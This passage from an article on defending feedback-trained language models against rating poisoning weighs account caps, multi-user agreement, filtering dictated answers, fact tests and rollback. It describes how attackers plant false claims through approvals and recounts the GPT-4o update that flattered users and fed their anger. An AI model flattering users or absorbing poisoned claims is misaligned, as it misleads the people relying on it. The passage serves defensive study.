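Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, so that no small group of users supplies a large part of the training data. If an attacker uses one account to supply 200 of 2,000 ratings, and no honest user supplies more than five, limiting every account to five leaves 1,800 honest ratings and five from the attacker.

| Attacker's accounts | Limit per account | Attacker's ratings | All ratings | Attacker's share |
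|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1,805 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

Five poisoned ratings would probably do little, since the smallest number tested in the financial-news experiment was ten and the effect became statistically significant only at 100. But with a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker could still submit the original 200 from 40 accounts. Bursztein reports a busy black market in accounts, which such limits have helped create. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

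The cap can also backfire if a few enthusiasts supply most of the honest ratings. If 100 honest users gave 18 ratings each, the cap would leave only 500 of their 1,800, and the 40 accounts would supply 200 of the remaining 700, or 29%. The cap also has to cover the whole period between updates, because one account allowed five ratings a day could submit 200 in 40 days.

### Requiring unrelated users to agree

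A developer could go further and use an approval only if several unrelated users approved the same claim. If each claim needed approval from three accounts, 200 poisoned examples would take 600 approvals, or 120 accounts giving five approvals each. An attacker with enough accounts can still outvote the honest users, as with medians and trimmed means.

Nobody has tested this rule against the rating attack, but one real campaign suggests its limits. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app. If the reviewers were separate people, a check for duplicate accounts would not have flagged them.

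The rule would also discard honest ratings on rare subjects. If only one doctor asks about an unusual disease and corrects the model's answer, no second user will confirm the correction. A developer could send such cases to a paid expert if there aren't too many.

### Ignoring ratings on dictated answers

The most direct defence is to exclude a rating when the answer mostly repeats what the user wrote, because the attack depends on that repetition. This would also have helped Tay if its operators had trained it on the conversations.

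The evidence for it is indirect but encouraging. When Hilel and colleagues checked how well their messages worked, Zephyr repeated the false statement word for word in 68% of its answers. Simply comparing each answer with the message would have flagged all of those. This check would do worse on the code experiment, where the user's message only requested the flaw and the model wrote most of the program. It could also miss a false statement that the model paraphrased.

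People often have good reason to ask a model to repeat their words, such as when it corrects their spelling. The developer would lose those ratings or have to use them only for training on editing. A more precise test would ask the model the question again without the user's extra instructions. If the model no longer makes the claim, the user's approval shouldn't count as evidence for it.

### Testing facts before each update

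Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed set of examples that a new classifier must get right before release. For a language model, this could be a list of important facts, such as the maximum doses of common drugs. A general test is no substitute, because the attack barely changed TinyMMLU scores.

The developer should test the model on each fact several times. For the made-up animals, the model chose the false statement 51% of the time after the weaker attack, so a single question would have missed the change almost half the time. With 20 questions, the old model would choose the false statement about once and the new one about ten times. For the financial news, the same test would give about seven false choices before the attack and 16 after it. Because even the old model makes some false choices, the developer has to compare the new model with it instead of expecting a perfect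 score. Multiple-choice questions are useful here, even though users seldom ask them, because they revealed changes that open questions missed.

A fixed list can't include claims that an attacker invents later. The developer could add questions about any new claim that appears repeatedly in the approved answers, and check those claims against an outside source such as a knowledge graph. Bursztein also suggests running the old and new versions on the same traffic and comparing their outputs. This could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but only if users ask about them.

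### Releasing in stages and rolling back

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, shows how these checks can fail without an attacker. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that several changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, had probably combined to cause the problem.

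OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A trial that relies on users' approval is a poor check on training that rewards the same approval. An attacker could make the check even less reliable by approving the poisoned model's answers during the trial.

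The rollback worked better. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

Restoring an earlier version of the model can undo a poisoned update without anyone finding the poisoned ratings, but someone has to notice a problem first. Many users could recognise flattery within days, but a false claim about one rare drug might go unnoticed through several updates, and by then the previous version could contain it too. The developer therefore needs to keep older versions and a record of which ratings went into each update. It also has to remove the bad ratings before training again,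 or the next update could teach the model the same false claim.
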